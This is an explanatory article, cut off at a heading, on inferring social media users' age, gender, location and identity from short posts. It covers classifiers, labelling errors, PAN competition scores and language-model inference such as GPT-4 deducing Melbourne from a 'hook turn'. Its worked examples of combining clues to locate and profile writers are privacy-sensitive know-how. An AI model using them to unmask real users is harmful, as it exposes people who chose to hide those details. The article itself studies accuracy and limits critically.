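# Inferring social media users' age, gender, location and identity from short texts, including users who hide or fake them

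## What profiling an author from short posts means

Author profiling means inferring a writer's traits, such as age group, gender, location, native language or occupation, from their writing. People do this informally when they form a picture of a stranger from a message. Software does it by comparing the wording of a text with many other texts whose writers' traits are recorded or, more recently, by giving the text to a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) and asking for the writer's traits. Police may want a description of an unknown writer when they have no suspects or too many. Companies want to know what sort of customer likes a product, and health researchers who study posts need the ages and sexes that platforms usually leave out.

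### Profiling and its neighbours

A profile describes a group of people, so one such as "woman in her thirties, hospital worker, north of England" can be entirely correct and still fit thousands of people.

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding which of several known people wrote a text. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues explain in *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* that attribution starts with writing samples from each candidate, whereas profiling has no candidates. The classic attribution case is the *Federalist Papers*, a set of American political essays, some of disputed authorship. Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022) recount in a survey of the field that researchers settled the dispute by comparing how often very common words occurred in the disputed essays and in the known writings of the three candidates. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) defines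 authorship verification as deciding whether the same person wrote two documents.

Account linking means establishing that two accounts belong to the same person, or that an account belongs to a named person. It can be done without analysing the wording of posts. *User Identity Linkage on Social Networks* (Senette, Siino and Tesconi, 2024) reviews methods that match profile details, activity or friendship patterns across platforms.

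These tasks can help one another, since a profile can shorten a list of candidates and linking two accounts gives the profiler more text. But they need separate tests. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, gave language models 20 of a Twitter user's older posts and asked which newer posts came from the same person. When the researchers changed how they picked the other people's posts, the models' scores moved by about 17 percentage points on average. A verification score therefore depends heavily on whose posts are in the comparison, and it doesn't measure whether the same model can guess the user's occupation, which the researchers tested separately.

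### Why wording carries clues

People who write in the same language and genre still write differently, and some of the differences correspond to the groups they belong to. Peersman and colleagues describe language use as a series of conscious and unconscious choices between words and grammatical alternatives, influenced by the writer's audience, background and aims.

Software can profile an author by counting features of their writing. Argamon and colleagues divided these features into content (what people write about) and style (how they write about it). Their style features were chiefly parts of speech and function words, such as "the", "of" and "my", which carry grammar more than subject matter. In the posts of 19,320 English-language bloggers, women used more personal pronouns, and men used more determiners and prepositions. Teenagers left the apostrophe out of "don't" and wrote about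 school and being bored. Bloggers in their twenties wrote about work and bars, and the oldest group, aged 33 to 47, wrote about spouses and children. Style can also reveal a writer's first language. Russian and Czech speakers tend to drop "the" in English because their languages have no definite article.

All of these are differences of rate, and the average blogger in that collection had written 7,250 words. A single post may hold a dozen function words, too few for a rate to mean much. With short posts, more of the work falls to subject matter and to disclosures, whether direct ("I'm 34") or indirect ("twenty years in this job"). Take an invented post:

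> Cant believe im on earlies again tmrw, 6am on the ward. Missed the last tram so my daughter's stopping at her nan's. Least its derby day sunday lol

| Words in the post | Kind of clue | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "my daughter" | Direct disclosure | A parent, so very probably an adult |
| "on earlies", "the ward" | Vocabulary, indirect disclosure | Shift work in a hospital, though not which job |
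| "nan", "stopping at" | Regional vocabulary | Britain, perhaps the north or the Midlands |
| "the last tram" | Subject matter | One of the few British cities with trams |
| "derby day" | Subject matter | Follows football; many readers will guess a man |
| "Cant", "im", "tmrw", "lol" | Spelling and slang | A young writer, going by the blog study |
| "my", "im" | Function words | Slightly more typical of women, but far too few to count |

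The spelling suggests a teenager, but the mention of a daughter suggests an adult, and a sensible reader would conclude that the author is an adult. A classifier (a model that assigns a text or a user to one of several groups) adds up the weights it has learned for each word, and the total could favor either age group. The location clues, by contrast, support each other. No single word names a town, but only a handful of towns fit the tram, the derby and the dialect together.

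Subject matter is also the clue most likely to mislead. When Argamon and colleagues sorted essays by the writer's native language, the words "restoration" and "comedy" indicated a Spanish speaker. The researchers attributed such differences to the topics the students were assigned.

### True, claimed and perceived traits

A user has a true age, a claimed age (the one given in the profile or posts) and a perceived age (the one readers infer from the text). The three often match, so they are easy to confuse.

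Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, used an online game to measure the gap between true and perceived traits. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets by each of 200 Dutch users and guessed the writer's gender and age. Of the 181 players who saw one set of tweets full of hearts and "loveyou", 77% thought a girl had written them. The writer was a 16-year-old boy who talked mostly with female friends and may have picked up their style. Across all 200 users, the majority guessed the person's sex correctly 84% of the time, and for 21 users both the crowd and an automatic classifier got it wrong. Players also underestimated the age of users past their late twenties, and the error grew with age.

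Language may follow a person's position in life more closely than their age in years. Nguyen and colleagues use a distinction from sociolinguistics between chronological age and social age, which depends on life events. A student and a parent of two may both be 30 but write very differently. Laws about minors depend on chronological age, so textual evidence can measure something slightly different from the age that matters legally.

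Language models can also mistake a formal young writer for an older one. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers on happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to an age. The teenager's answer was the most formal. DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults in 38 of 42 trials, while Claude Fable 5 matched it correctly in 33 of 36. The test shows that models can make this error, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because Lee used only three texts and chose them to run against stereotype.

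Training a classifier on perceived traits instead of true ones can make it less accurate. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, trained two gender classifiers on the same 2,607 Twitter users. One learned from the users' own statements and the other from the majority opinion of nine readers. On new users, the first was right 85.3% of the time and the second 83.4%. The second did worse mainly on men, whom the readers had tended to mistake for women. It correctly identified 79% of them, compared with 86% for the first. Personality research distinguishes between predicting true and perceived traits. According to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), "recognition" targets the traits people report about themselves, while another branch of the work predicts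 the traits others see in them.

Even the better classifier was trained on what users said about themselves. In such studies, the ground truth (the trait values researchers treat as correct) is very often what users wrote in their profiles. These claims are a reasonable substitute for the truth as long as nearly all users are honest.

### Honest, concealing and pretending users

An honest user may leave out their age or town but does not try to disguise either. The task is to infer the user's true traits, and the text is fair evidence of them.

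Users who want to hide a trait remove or blur the clues to it, for example by leaving out place names, not mentioning their children, or perhaps flattening their style. The text may then no longer contain enough information to infer the trait. An analyst might notice that someone has scrubbed an account without learning anything about that person, and the correct result is then "unknown". Many people hide these details for ordinary privacy reasons.

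A user with a false persona claims traits they do not have and imitates the clues that go with them, as when an adult poses as a 14-year-old. The task is then to determine whether the claim is false. Peersman and colleagues call hiding "obfuscation" and pretending "imitation".

If a user imitates a persona well, a program designed to profile honest users will report the persona's traits as the user's own. Checking a claim requires comparing it with the text, and a mismatch can have an innocent explanation. The 16-year-old boy in the Dutch game, for example, would have looked like a girl with a false profile. Showing that a claim is false also may not reveal the truth. If a user claims to be 14 but writes like an adult, they might be 19 or 50. Analysts rarely know beforehand whether a user is honest, so they can't assume that accuracy measured on honest users applies to users who hide or fake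 their traits. Experiments in which people write under false personas are designed to measure the difference in accuracy.

### How to read the scores

Suppose a platform wants to find users under 18. It runs a classifier on 100 accounts, 20 of which belong to minors. The classifier gives each prediction a probability, and the system returns "unknown" if that probability is below a threshold set by the platform, called the abstention threshold.

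| | Predicted under 18 | Predicted adult | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really under 18 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Really adult | 6 | 64 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 67 | 15 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. The system answered for 85 accounts and got 76 of them right, which is 89%. Over all 100 accounts, however, it produced 76 right answers, and someone who called every account adult would have produced 80. That lazy strategy, always naming the largest group, is the majority baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without it. (On the 85 answered accounts the baseline is 82%, so the classifier does beat it there, modestly.)

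The baseline finds no minors, so accuracy alone is not enough. Precision is the share of the system's "under 18" predictions that are correct, here 12 of 18, or 67%. Recall is the share of actual minors that the system finds, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Recall would be 80% if it counted only the minors for whom the system gave an answer, so it matters whether a published figure includes abstentions. Many studies also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.63 here.

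Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of checked accounts that belong to the group. If 20 of 1,000 accounts belonged to minors and the system made errors at the same rates, it would find 12 of them but also flag about 74 adults. Precision would drop from 67% to 14%.

Abstaining helps only when a model's confidence is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. Lee found that for five of the six language models in the exam-answer test, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers, so a confidence threshold discards right answers along with wrong ones.

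Published scores also depend on how researchers pose the problem. Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017) reviewed 91 studies in *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* and found that the average F1 for age fell from 0.91 with two age groups to 0.73 with three. They warn that accuracy, the measure the studies reported most, overstates a model's performance when one group is much larger than the rest. Where a system predicts age in years, the usual score is the average error. In the study by Flekova and colleagues, the mean of nine readers' guesses was off by 6.05 years on average, compared with 8.61 years if everyone were assigned the sample's average age.

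### From blogs to language models

Early research relied on blogs, which were public, long and often listed the blogger's age and gender. In the 2000s researchers trained classifiers on tens of thousands of them, and those studies produced most of the familiar findings about pronouns, prepositions and missing apostrophes. *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* (Peersman, Daelemans and Van Vaerenbergh, 2011) used shorter texts, posts from the Belgian network Netlog that averaged 12 words and symbols, and aimed to flag adults who posed as adolescents. Twitter then became the main source of data, and 57 of the 91 studies in the review by Cesare and colleagues used it.

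From 2013 PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics, gave research teams common data and a hidden test set, which made their results comparable. Accuracy was sometimes low, and in PAN's *Author Profiling 2014* (2014) the winning team averaged 29% against a baseline of 14%. Since 2023 attention has moved to large language models, which can profile a writer without training for the task. The turning point was a study by Staab and colleagues, which, according to *SPARC* (2026), had models infer eight traits from 520 real Reddit profiles. The team did not release the profiles because they were too sensitive, and other researchers have since built artificial ones to test on. Current systems combine indirect clues from a user's whole history. *GraphProfiler* (2026) reports an 86.7% success rate for one of them on artificial profiles, whose makers know every true trait in advance.

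## Labelling users and training a classifier on their words

From the early 2000s until large language models arrived, researchers built nearly every author profiler by training a classifier on posts by users whose traits they had on record. The scores that follow date from 2011 to 2019, so they are not a guide to what software can do now. The problems with labels are still relevant, because anyone who tests a language model on real users needs records of who those users are, and those records are prone to the same errors.

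### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to get are the details in users' own profiles. Netlog gave Peersman and colleagues the age, gender and location of about 133,000 users along with their posts. The researchers could not check that many profiles by hand, so they assumed that few were false and treated those as noise. But users have reasons to enter a wrong age. A 12-year-old may want an account on a site that admits nobody under 13, and an adult may want to talk to 14-year-olds.

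Researchers can also work out age from other things people state. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organisers of the PAN competitions searched for LinkedIn profiles that named a Twitter account. Where a profile gave no birth date, they estimated the person's age group from the year they started a degree, so a start between 1997 and 2006 meant 25 to 34. This works for people who enrol at 18, but someone who enrolled in 2000 at the age of 30 was 44 when the organisers did this in 2014, and got a label at least ten years too young. The organisers determined gender from the person's name and photograph.

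Researchers can also survey users directly, and volunteers have less reason to lie to a researcher than to a website. In *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015*, Rangel, Celli and colleagues (2015) recruited Twitter users through an online personality test, where the users also reported their age and gender and agreed to share their tweets. But few people volunteer (the Dutch test set had 32), and people who enjoy personality tests may not write like people who don't.

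Researchers can label public figures by looking up their traits. Daelemans, Kestemont and colleagues (2019), in *Overview of PAN 2019*, matched verified Twitter accounts to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and estimated that only 0.6% of the matches were wrong. This gave them 48,335 celebrities with an average of 2,181 tweets each. These may be the most accurate labels in the field, but celebrities write for an audience and may have staff who write some of their posts, so a classifier trained on famous 50-year-olds may not work well on other 50-year-olds.

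When researchers have no better source of labels, they guess them. Daneshvar's master's thesis, *User Modeling in Social Media* (2019), used a collection of 248,932 Canadian Twitter users from a polling company. The company had estimated each user's gender and age from first names, using birth records, and from profile pictures, using face-analysis software. For 52% of users, this gave one gender a probability of at least 98%. For another 36%, the two genders were about equally likely. Daneshvar kept only the clear cases. That makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes people with ambiguous names or no face in their picture, so a classifier's score on the remaining users doesn't show how well it works on the people removed.

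The same procedure worked badly for age, because few first names belong to a single generation. It assigned an age group with 98% confidence to only 3.4% of users, and for three of the six groups Daneshvar had to accept labels with a probability as low as 40%. The classifier trained on these labels reached F1 scores between 0.18 and 0.32 across the groups, where guessing would give about 0.17. Daneshvar blamed the labels for the low scores, and the three groups with the best labels got the best scores. Still, we can't tell from a result like this how much information about age the tweets contained.

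### What readers get wrong

Researchers without profiles or names to go on can pay people to read posts and guess the writer's gender or age. Flekova and colleagues, whose classifier did worse when trained on such guesses, also studied the readers. Each reader saw 20 tweets by one user, chose "male" or "female" or gave an age, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, for two cents a guess. The researchers mixed in accounts that stated the answer outright, and they banned 28 readers who got such accounts wrong twice.

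A single reader guessed the user's gender correctly 75.7% of the time, and the majority vote of nine readers was correct 85.8% of the time. Most of that gain came from the first two extra readers, and going beyond five added almost nothing. A single guess of the user's age was off by 7.3 years on average. Readers guessed too low, and the error grew steeply with the user's real age (correlation 0.82).

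Adding readers removes individual quirks but not the mistakes that readers share. The stereotypes in the study were mostly right in direction but too strong. Men tweeted more about sport, politics, business and technology, and women more about feelings, shopping and housework, but the readers relied on these topics more than the data justified. They took news and longer words as signs of age, and slang and the word "I" as signs of youth. One stereotype, that younger users are angrier, was unfounded, as anger had no relation to age in the tweets.

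Readers' confidence ratings helped a little in telling correct guesses from wrong ones. Correct gender guesses had an average rating of 3.47 and wrong ones 2.84, but gender guesses rated 1 were about as accurate as those rated 3. Readers felt surest when a user mentioned family, as with "husband".

Flekova and colleagues then trained a classifier on 11,196 other users, with gender taken from the users' own profiles, and ran it on the accounts the readers had judged. It identified gender correctly for 82.9% of them, which was better than a single reader but worse than nine readers together. Readers more often mistook men for women, while the classifier more often mistook women for men, so a simple combination of the two reached 87.7%. This is a reason to treat human guesses as extra evidence about a user.

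### What false labels do to a score

Suppose that a classifier has a true accuracy of *a* in a task with two groups, and that a share *e* of the labels are false. A prediction counts as correct in two situations. Either the classifier is right and the label is true, which happens in a(1−e) of cases, or the classifier is wrong and the label is false too. With only two groups, a wrong prediction and a false label must agree, and this adds (1−a)e. The measured accuracy is therefore

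a(1−e) + (1−a)e

If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% and 5% of the labels are false, it agrees with a correct label in 85.5% of cases and with a false one in 0.5%, so the researcher measures 86%. A perfect classifier would score 95% on the same labels. The true accuracy equals the measured accuracy minus *e*, the share of false labels, divided by (1−2e). If a classifier scores 88% and 5% of the labels are false, its true accuracy is about 92%. Researchers seldom know *e*, and neither of the Netlog studies below measured it.

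The formula assumes that false labels are independent of the classifier's mistakes, but users who pretend violate that assumption. Suppose a man of 40 claims to be 14. If he writes like himself and the classifier labels him an adult, the researcher counts an error. If he imitates a teenager well enough that the classifier labels him a minor, the prediction matches his false label and the researcher counts a success, which raises the measured score. When his posts are used for training, the classifier also learns his wording as an example of how 14-year-olds write.

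Labels based on users' own claims can have a low error rate overall but a much higher one in the group of interest. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 accounts belong to minors. If 200 minors claim to be adults and 100 adults claim to be minors, 3% of the labels are false. But of the 900 accounts labelled as minors', 100 (11%) belong to adults.

### From posts to a prediction

Researchers begin by cleaning the text. Netlog posts often quoted earlier posts by other people, so Peersman and colleagues kept only the last post in each exchange, the one whose author they knew. They converted capitals to lowercase and cut longer runs of a letter to three, so that "niiiiiice" and "niiice" count as the same word. They kept emoticons as separate words. Cleaning can also remove useful evidence. When Daneshvar removed hashtags from tweets, accuracy on gender fell from 79.1% to 77.4%. Most other cleaning steps changed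 accuracy by less than half a percentage point, well within the variation between test runs.

The next step is to turn the text into counts of n-grams, which are runs of n words or characters. For example, "so bored today" contains three single words, two word pairs ("so bored" and "bored today") and, inside "bored", the character trigrams "bor", "ore" and "red". Character n-grams work well with bad spelling, since "bord" still contains "bor". They also capture word endings, emoticons and punctuation habits. Programs that label nouns and verbs work much less well on chat. Peersman and colleagues found that one such program labelled "dak", which Flemish chatters used for "dat ik" ("that I"), as the noun for "roof".

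Raw counts give too much importance to words that everyone uses, so researchers usually weight each word less the more users use it. Daneshvar also replaced each count with 1 plus its natural logarithm. A word that a user writes ten times then counts as 3.3 instead of 10, and this change alone raised accuracy by about two points.

A large collection yields millions of n-grams, most of them useless, so many researchers keep only a selection. The Netlog researchers used the chi-square statistic, which compares how often each group uses a word with how often it would if the groups didn't differ. Suppose "homework" appears in 300 of 10,000 teenagers' posts and 100 of 10,000 adults' posts. Without a difference, each group would have 200, and chi-square comes to 102. A rare word that appears in three teenagers' posts and one adult's post has the same three-to-one ratio, but its chi-square is only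 about 1, so the researcher drops it. The selection must use only the training posts, because otherwise the classifier is built partly from the answers it will be tested on.

The selected words then have to add up to a prediction. The easiest way to see how is through likelihood ratios, which state how many times more often teenagers use a word than adults do. Here is an invented post with three informative words:

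| Word | Teen-to-adult ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| "homework" | 3 | 3 |
| "bored" | 2 | 6 |
| "meeting" | 0.5 | 3 |

Together, the words triple the odds that the writer is a teenager. If half of the writers are teenagers, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If only one writer in ten is a teenager, the odds for the same post go from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Researchers often train and test classifiers on groups of equal size, so the probabilities from these classifiers are based on starting odds of 1:1, even where teenagers are rarer.

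Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the words are independent, which they rarely are. A teenager who mentions homework is more likely to mention a teacher, so the calculation counts nearly the same clue twice. The support vector machine, the classifier in most of these studies, gives each n-gram a weight, adds up the weights for a text and compares the total with a cut-off. It partly avoids the double counting because it sets all the weights together during training. It chooses weights that keep the two groups as far from the cut-off as possible, while allowing some examples on the wrong side. In Daneshvar's comparison on English tweets, the support vector machine got 79.1% right on gender, and a classifier that multiplies ratios as in the table got 76.2%.

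Researchers then need to test the classifier on texts it has not seen. In ten-fold cross-validation they divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The score is the average of the ten results. Peersman and colleagues randomly divided the data by post rather than by user, so one person's posts could appear in both the training and test data. Older users were scarce on Netlog, and the 10,000 posts from the oldest group probably included several by the same people. If so, the classifier could score higher by recognising individual habits that have little to do with age, such as a favourite emoticon.

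### Teenagers and adults on Netlog

The Netlog study is still useful because it was large and its posts were short, averaging 12.2 words and symbols. Peersman and colleagues had 1,537,283 posts in Flemish Dutch, more than four in five of them written by teenagers. The researchers wanted to detect adults who pose as adolescents, so they took their age limits from Belgian law, which sets the age of consent at 16 and adulthood at 18. They compared posts by 11- to 15-year-olds with posts by each of three older groups, using equal numbers on each side so that guessing would score 50%.

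| Under 16 compared with | 10,000 posts per group | 5,000 posts per group | 1,000 posts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and over | 71.3% | 71.1% | 65.6% |
| 18 and over | 80.8% | 79.9% | 77.4% |
| 25 and over | 88.2% | 87.7% | 85.6% |

Accuracy rises from 71.3% to 88.2% because the last comparison leaves out everyone between 16 and 24, which makes the task easier. A platform can't remove those users before it runs the software, because it would need to know their ages. For a mixed population of teenagers and adults, 71.3% is the more relevant figure, and it means the software put more than one post in four in the wrong age group.

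Single words worked better than word pairs, word triples or any of the character n-grams, and the best results used the 50,000 words with the highest chi-square scores. Informative words included "bro", "grts" (greetings) and "fotokes" (little photos).

When the researchers added gender, so that the classifier had to choose among four groups (under 16 or at least 25, male or female), its accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Age was easier to classify than gender. The classifier mistook about 20% of the posts by men of 25 and over for posts by women of that age, and about 12% for posts by minors. These results come from users whom the researchers believed were honest, and the researchers noted that they did not know how the classifier would do on an adult posing as an adolescent.

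Van de Loo, De Pauw and Daelemans (2016), in *Text-Based Age and Gender Prediction for Online Safety Monitoring*, returned to the same network with 379,769 posts by 86,610 users. They merged each user's posts into one document, so no one could appear in both the training and test data, and kept the real mix of ages for their main results. They used a total of 15,000 word and character n-grams as features. They moved the dividing age up year by year from 16 to 28 instead of removing the people in the middle.

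Accuracy rose from 76.7% with the line between younger and older users at 16 to 91.7% with the line at 28. Part of this rise came from the mix of ages. The most common ages among these users were 14 and 15, so moving the line up makes the younger group larger, and a program that always answers "younger" scores better. Accuracy still rose when the researchers balanced the groups, but moving the line up also leaves fewer users close to it, and those are the users the classifier most often gets wrong. This was true wherever the researchers drew the line, as one would expect, since people's writing doesn't change abruptly at a particular age.

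For a moderator, the results for under-16s are more informative than the overall accuracy. The classifier found 78.5% of the under-16s, and 76.0% of the users it put in that group belonged there. Many of the others were 16 or 17, so 91.1% of the group were under 18. Van de Loo and colleagues then set the age boundary in training at 17 to find more under-16s. Recall rose to 90.0%, but precision fell to 68.8%. They warned that the gains might not carry over to new users, because they had compared several such settings on the same data they used to calculate the scores.

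Gender was harder to predict, with an accuracy of 68.8%, while always answering "female" would have scored 59%. The classifier found 79.7% of the women but only 53.0% of the men. With equal numbers of each, it did better on men than on women, so the imbalance in the data probably caused most of the gap.

### The PAN competitions

Most of the comparable scores for adults come from PAN. The text came mainly from Twitter, and each user contributed many tweets (exactly 100 in 2018 and 2019), which makes these tests much easier than tests on single posts. The table shows the leading scores.

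| Competition | Accounts in the test | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, English | 142 | 85.9% | 83.8% |
| 2015, Spanish | 88 | 96.6% | 79.5% |
| 2015, Dutch | 32 | 96.9% | not tested |
| 2018, English | 1,900 | 82.2% | not tested |
| 2018, Spanish | 2,200 | 82.0% | not tested |
| 2018, Arabic | 1,000 | 80.9% | not tested |
| 2019, English | 2,640, half of them bots | about 84% | not tested |
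| 2019, Spanish | 1,800, half of them bots | about 82% | not tested |

The highest scores are the least reliable. The Dutch score of 96.9% comes from classifying 31 of 32 users correctly, and one more mistake would have lowered it by three points. A system that is right 85% of the time would get at least 31 out of 32 about once in 27 attempts, and some 20 teams took part, so the winner's score reflects a good deal of luck. In the larger and more reliable tests of 2018 and 2019, gender accuracy was a little above 80% in each language.

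The organisers used four age groups (18–24, 25–34, 35–49, and 50 and over). The 25–34 group made up 41% of the English test users, so the age accuracy of 83.8% was about double what a program would get by always naming that group. None of the groups included anyone under 18, so the result does not show whether a program could tell a 15-year-old from a 20-year-old.

Daneshvar's system, which won on text in 2018, was an ordinary support vector machine using word and character n-grams. In the thesis, it also beat several neural networks by at least about four points. The best system overall the following year was again a support vector machine using n-grams. Daneshvar also tested the classifier on users from another collection. Trained on the PAN users, it predicted gender correctly for 80.7% of 4,444 users from the Canadian collection, compared with 82.2% on PAN's own test. Trained on the Canadian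 users and tested on PAN, it got 81.6% right. These results are encouraging, but both collections consist of English tweets and took their gender labels from names and pictures.

Classifiers did worse on traits with more possible values. Teams had to predict each celebrity's gender, birth year, degree of fame and which of eight occupations they had. On one of the two test sets, the winning team's F1 was 0.73 for gender, 0.62 for birth year and 0.52 for occupation, compared with 0.34, 0.12 and 0.13 for random guessing. The organisers counted a birth year as correct if it fell within a margin of two to nine years, which was wider for older people.

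### Words that point to a place

The same calculation can infer location, with many groups instead of two. Place names and local teams are the most obvious clues, and dialect is a subtler one. Flemish chat users write as they speak, and Peersman and colleagues found regional differences in their spelling. An Antwerp user wrote "hedde gij" where standard Dutch has "heb jij" ("have you"), and a West Flemish user wrote "zitn kik" for "zit ik" ("am I"). Huang and Paul found similar variation in English social media, where wording differs by country, region, age and gender, and their text classifiers did better once adapted to these differences.

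Take an invented example in which an analyst has three candidate towns and two local words, and knows how often people in each town use them per 100,000 words:

| Town | Share of candidates | First word | Second word | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 14% |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 17% |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 69% |

Town C comes out well ahead, even though it has the fewest candidates and people in all three towns use both words. The 69% holds only if the user lives in one of these towns. An analyst who left the right town off the list would still get a confident answer, but it would be wrong.

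Location is also hard to label, because "where a user is from" can mean several things. Some users let Twitter attach the phone's position to each tweet. The company behind Daneshvar's Canadian data grouped those positions and took the largest cluster as the user's home. For everyone else it relied on what users typed in the location field, which could be a city, a street address or "Earth". These two steps gave it a municipality for 201,775 of the 248,932 users, or 81%. PAN's organisers started from tweets posted within ten kilometres of chosen cities, which would also include visitors. Dialect instead reflects where a person learned to talk, so a man who grew up in Antwerp may still write "hedde gij" long after moving to Ghent.

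The Flemish studies don't measure how often dialect words lead to the right place. Both took users' locations from Netlog and predicted only age and gender. Their examples show that dialect words can hint at a user's location, but an analyst who relies on them would need a separate test that measures the distance between the guessed and real places.

### Other genres, other languages, later years

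A classifier learns patterns from its training texts, and some of these patterns depend on the genre, such as tweets, blogs or reviews. Daneshvar describes an early experiment in which Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni trained a gender classifier on fiction and tested it on non-fiction. The classifier was 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

PAN's 2016 competition focused on classifying authors across genres. The 22 teams trained their classifiers on tweets, and the organizers tested them on other kinds of text. On English social media posts, the best team identified gender correctly 55.8% of the time, and only two of the 17 teams tested beat a program that guessed at random and happened to score 54.0%. On Dutch student reviews, the best score was 61.8%, and five of 18 teams beat the random program.

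The change of genre does not fully explain these low English scores. Rangel and colleagues point out that in 2014 other teams were tested on the same English posts after training on posts of the same kind, and the best of them reached only 54.2%. So these users were hard to classify whatever the training data. Wrong labels alone are an unlikely explanation, because by the formula above, a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would score 56% only if 40% of the labels were false. For Spanish, the best age score on the social media posts fell from 48.9% in 2014 to 35.9% in 2016, and the change of genre does seem to have caused that drop.

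On English blogs, by contrast, teams that trained on tweets got up to 75.6% on gender and 59.0% on age (with five age groups), better than the 2014 teams did. The organisers had picked the bloggers and the Twitter users by the same method, through LinkedIn. Perhaps the two groups were so alike that the difference between blogs and tweets mattered less, though the scores are rough because the test had only 78 bloggers. For anyone applying a published classifier, it matters whether its training users resemble the target users in who they are as well as in what they write.

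A classifier has to be retrained for each language, because a list of English words and weights is no use on Arabic. Daneshvar trained a separate classifier for each of three languages and chose the settings for each. The final accuracies were within about a point of one another, so the method worked about equally well in all three. It does need labelled users in every language, and the Flemish material shows that chat can differ enough from the standard language to make ordinary tools fail.

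Time is the least tested of the three. Peersman and colleagues expected chat language to change so fast, especially among adolescents, that a classifier would need constant retraining. They reduced the training data to see how much retraining would require. With 1,000 posts per group instead of 10,000, accuracy fell by 2.6 to 5.7 points, so regular retraining looked feasible for a network that received at least 10,000 posts a day. They didn't measure how quickly an old classifier loses accuracy. The later Netlog study didn't either, because its training and test posts all came from the winter of 2010–11.

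Data from a single winter also can't show whether "fotokes" is typical of 15-year-olds in any year or of people born around 1995. In the first case, its weight in the classifier stays useful as new teenagers arrive, but in the second, the word now points to someone of about 30.

### What two-way gender labels leave out

Nearly every gender score above comes from a choice between "male" and "female". Flekova and colleagues gave their readers no third option. The organisers of the 2018 competition labelled users with a dictionary of first names that excluded ambiguous ones, then had people check the labels against each user's photo and profile. Daneshvar acknowledged that using two categories leaves out non-binary people, and attributed the choice to the available data. A classifier trained this way will label every user a man or a woman, including users for whom neither is right. The published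 accuracy doesn't count those mistakes, because the test data either leaves such users out or labels them male or female.

The 2019 celebrity task was PAN's first with a non-binary category, which was possible because Wikidata records non-binary gender. Daelemans and colleagues scored the task with an average that gives every user equal weight, to reflect how common each group is. A team could therefore misclassify every non-binary celebrity and lose very little of its score.

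## Asking a large language model to infer traits

A support vector machine gives weight only to words that appeared in its training texts, so the phrase "hook turn" has no effect on its prediction if no labelled user wrote it. A large language model is trained on a huge amount of general text, some of which describes the hook turn as a traffic manoeuvre typical of Melbourne. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a comment by someone who kept getting stuck at a junction waiting for a hook turn, and the model inferred Melbourne.

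### What changes without training

Researchers who prompt a language model need labelled users only to test it. They describe the task in ordinary words, paste in the posts and ask for as many traits as they like, including ones for which nobody has collected training data. The model can name a town freely, whereas a classifier has to pick one from a list. It can also write an explanation for each guess, though the explanation may not reflect how it reached the guess.

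Much of this reasoning starts from what people write about. Staab and colleagues published invented comments modelled on real ones, and these contain the following clues:

| What the writer mentions | What a reader has to know | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory "RS" before university in Switzerland | RS is military recruit school, which is compulsory only for men | Male |
| Seeing the 1969 moon landing while in first grade | First-graders are about six | Born around 1963 |
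| Fares that drop at 6:30, and a one-zone ticket near Stanley Park | Stanley Park is in Vancouver | Lives in Vancouver |
| "NS guys" who deserve a seat at hawker centres | NS is national service, and hawker centres are food courts | Lives in Singapore |

Each inference requires a fact about the world and a step of reasoning, which n-gram classifiers lack. The inferences can still be wrong. For example, a tourist can also buy a one-zone ticket near Stanley Park.

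A model can reveal personal details without inferring them. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish inference from memorisation, where a model repeats personal details from its training data, and from aggregation, where it searches the web and collects facts scattered across different sites. They classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from the past decade and found that fewer than 8% dealt with inference, aggregation or leaks by AI agents. The distinction matters when interpreting test scores, because a model that has memorised details about a user may do much worse on a user who was not in its training data.

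### Ranked guesses and how to score them

Staab and colleagues define the task as follows. A user *u* has written a text *t*. The researcher puts *t* between a fixed opening and a fixed closing instruction, and the model returns a ranked list of guesses for each trait, here three of them: g₁, g₂, g₃. If *y* is the correct value, then

top-k accuracy = the share of user–trait pairs for which *y* is among g₁ to g_k

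If a user lives in Leeds and the model guesses Manchester, Leeds and Sheffield, in that order, the answer counts as wrong under top-1 accuracy but right under top-3 accuracy. The instructions are the same for every user, so all the clues must come from the user's text or the model's general knowledge.

Free-form answers are harder to mark than a choice between two groups. Staab and colleagues used software to compare the answers with the labels, had GPT-4 judge those that didn't match, and checked the remaining ones by hand. If the user lived in Cleveland, "Ohio" went into a separate "less precise" category. An age within five years of the label counted as correct, so 21 was a correct guess for a 17-year-old. A high score for age therefore doesn't mean that the model can tell minors from adults.

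Top-3 accuracy also overstates how well a model infers traits with few possible values. In this study, sex had two options, so three guesses could cover both, and relationship status had four, so three guesses could cover all but one.

### GPT-4 on 520 Reddit profiles

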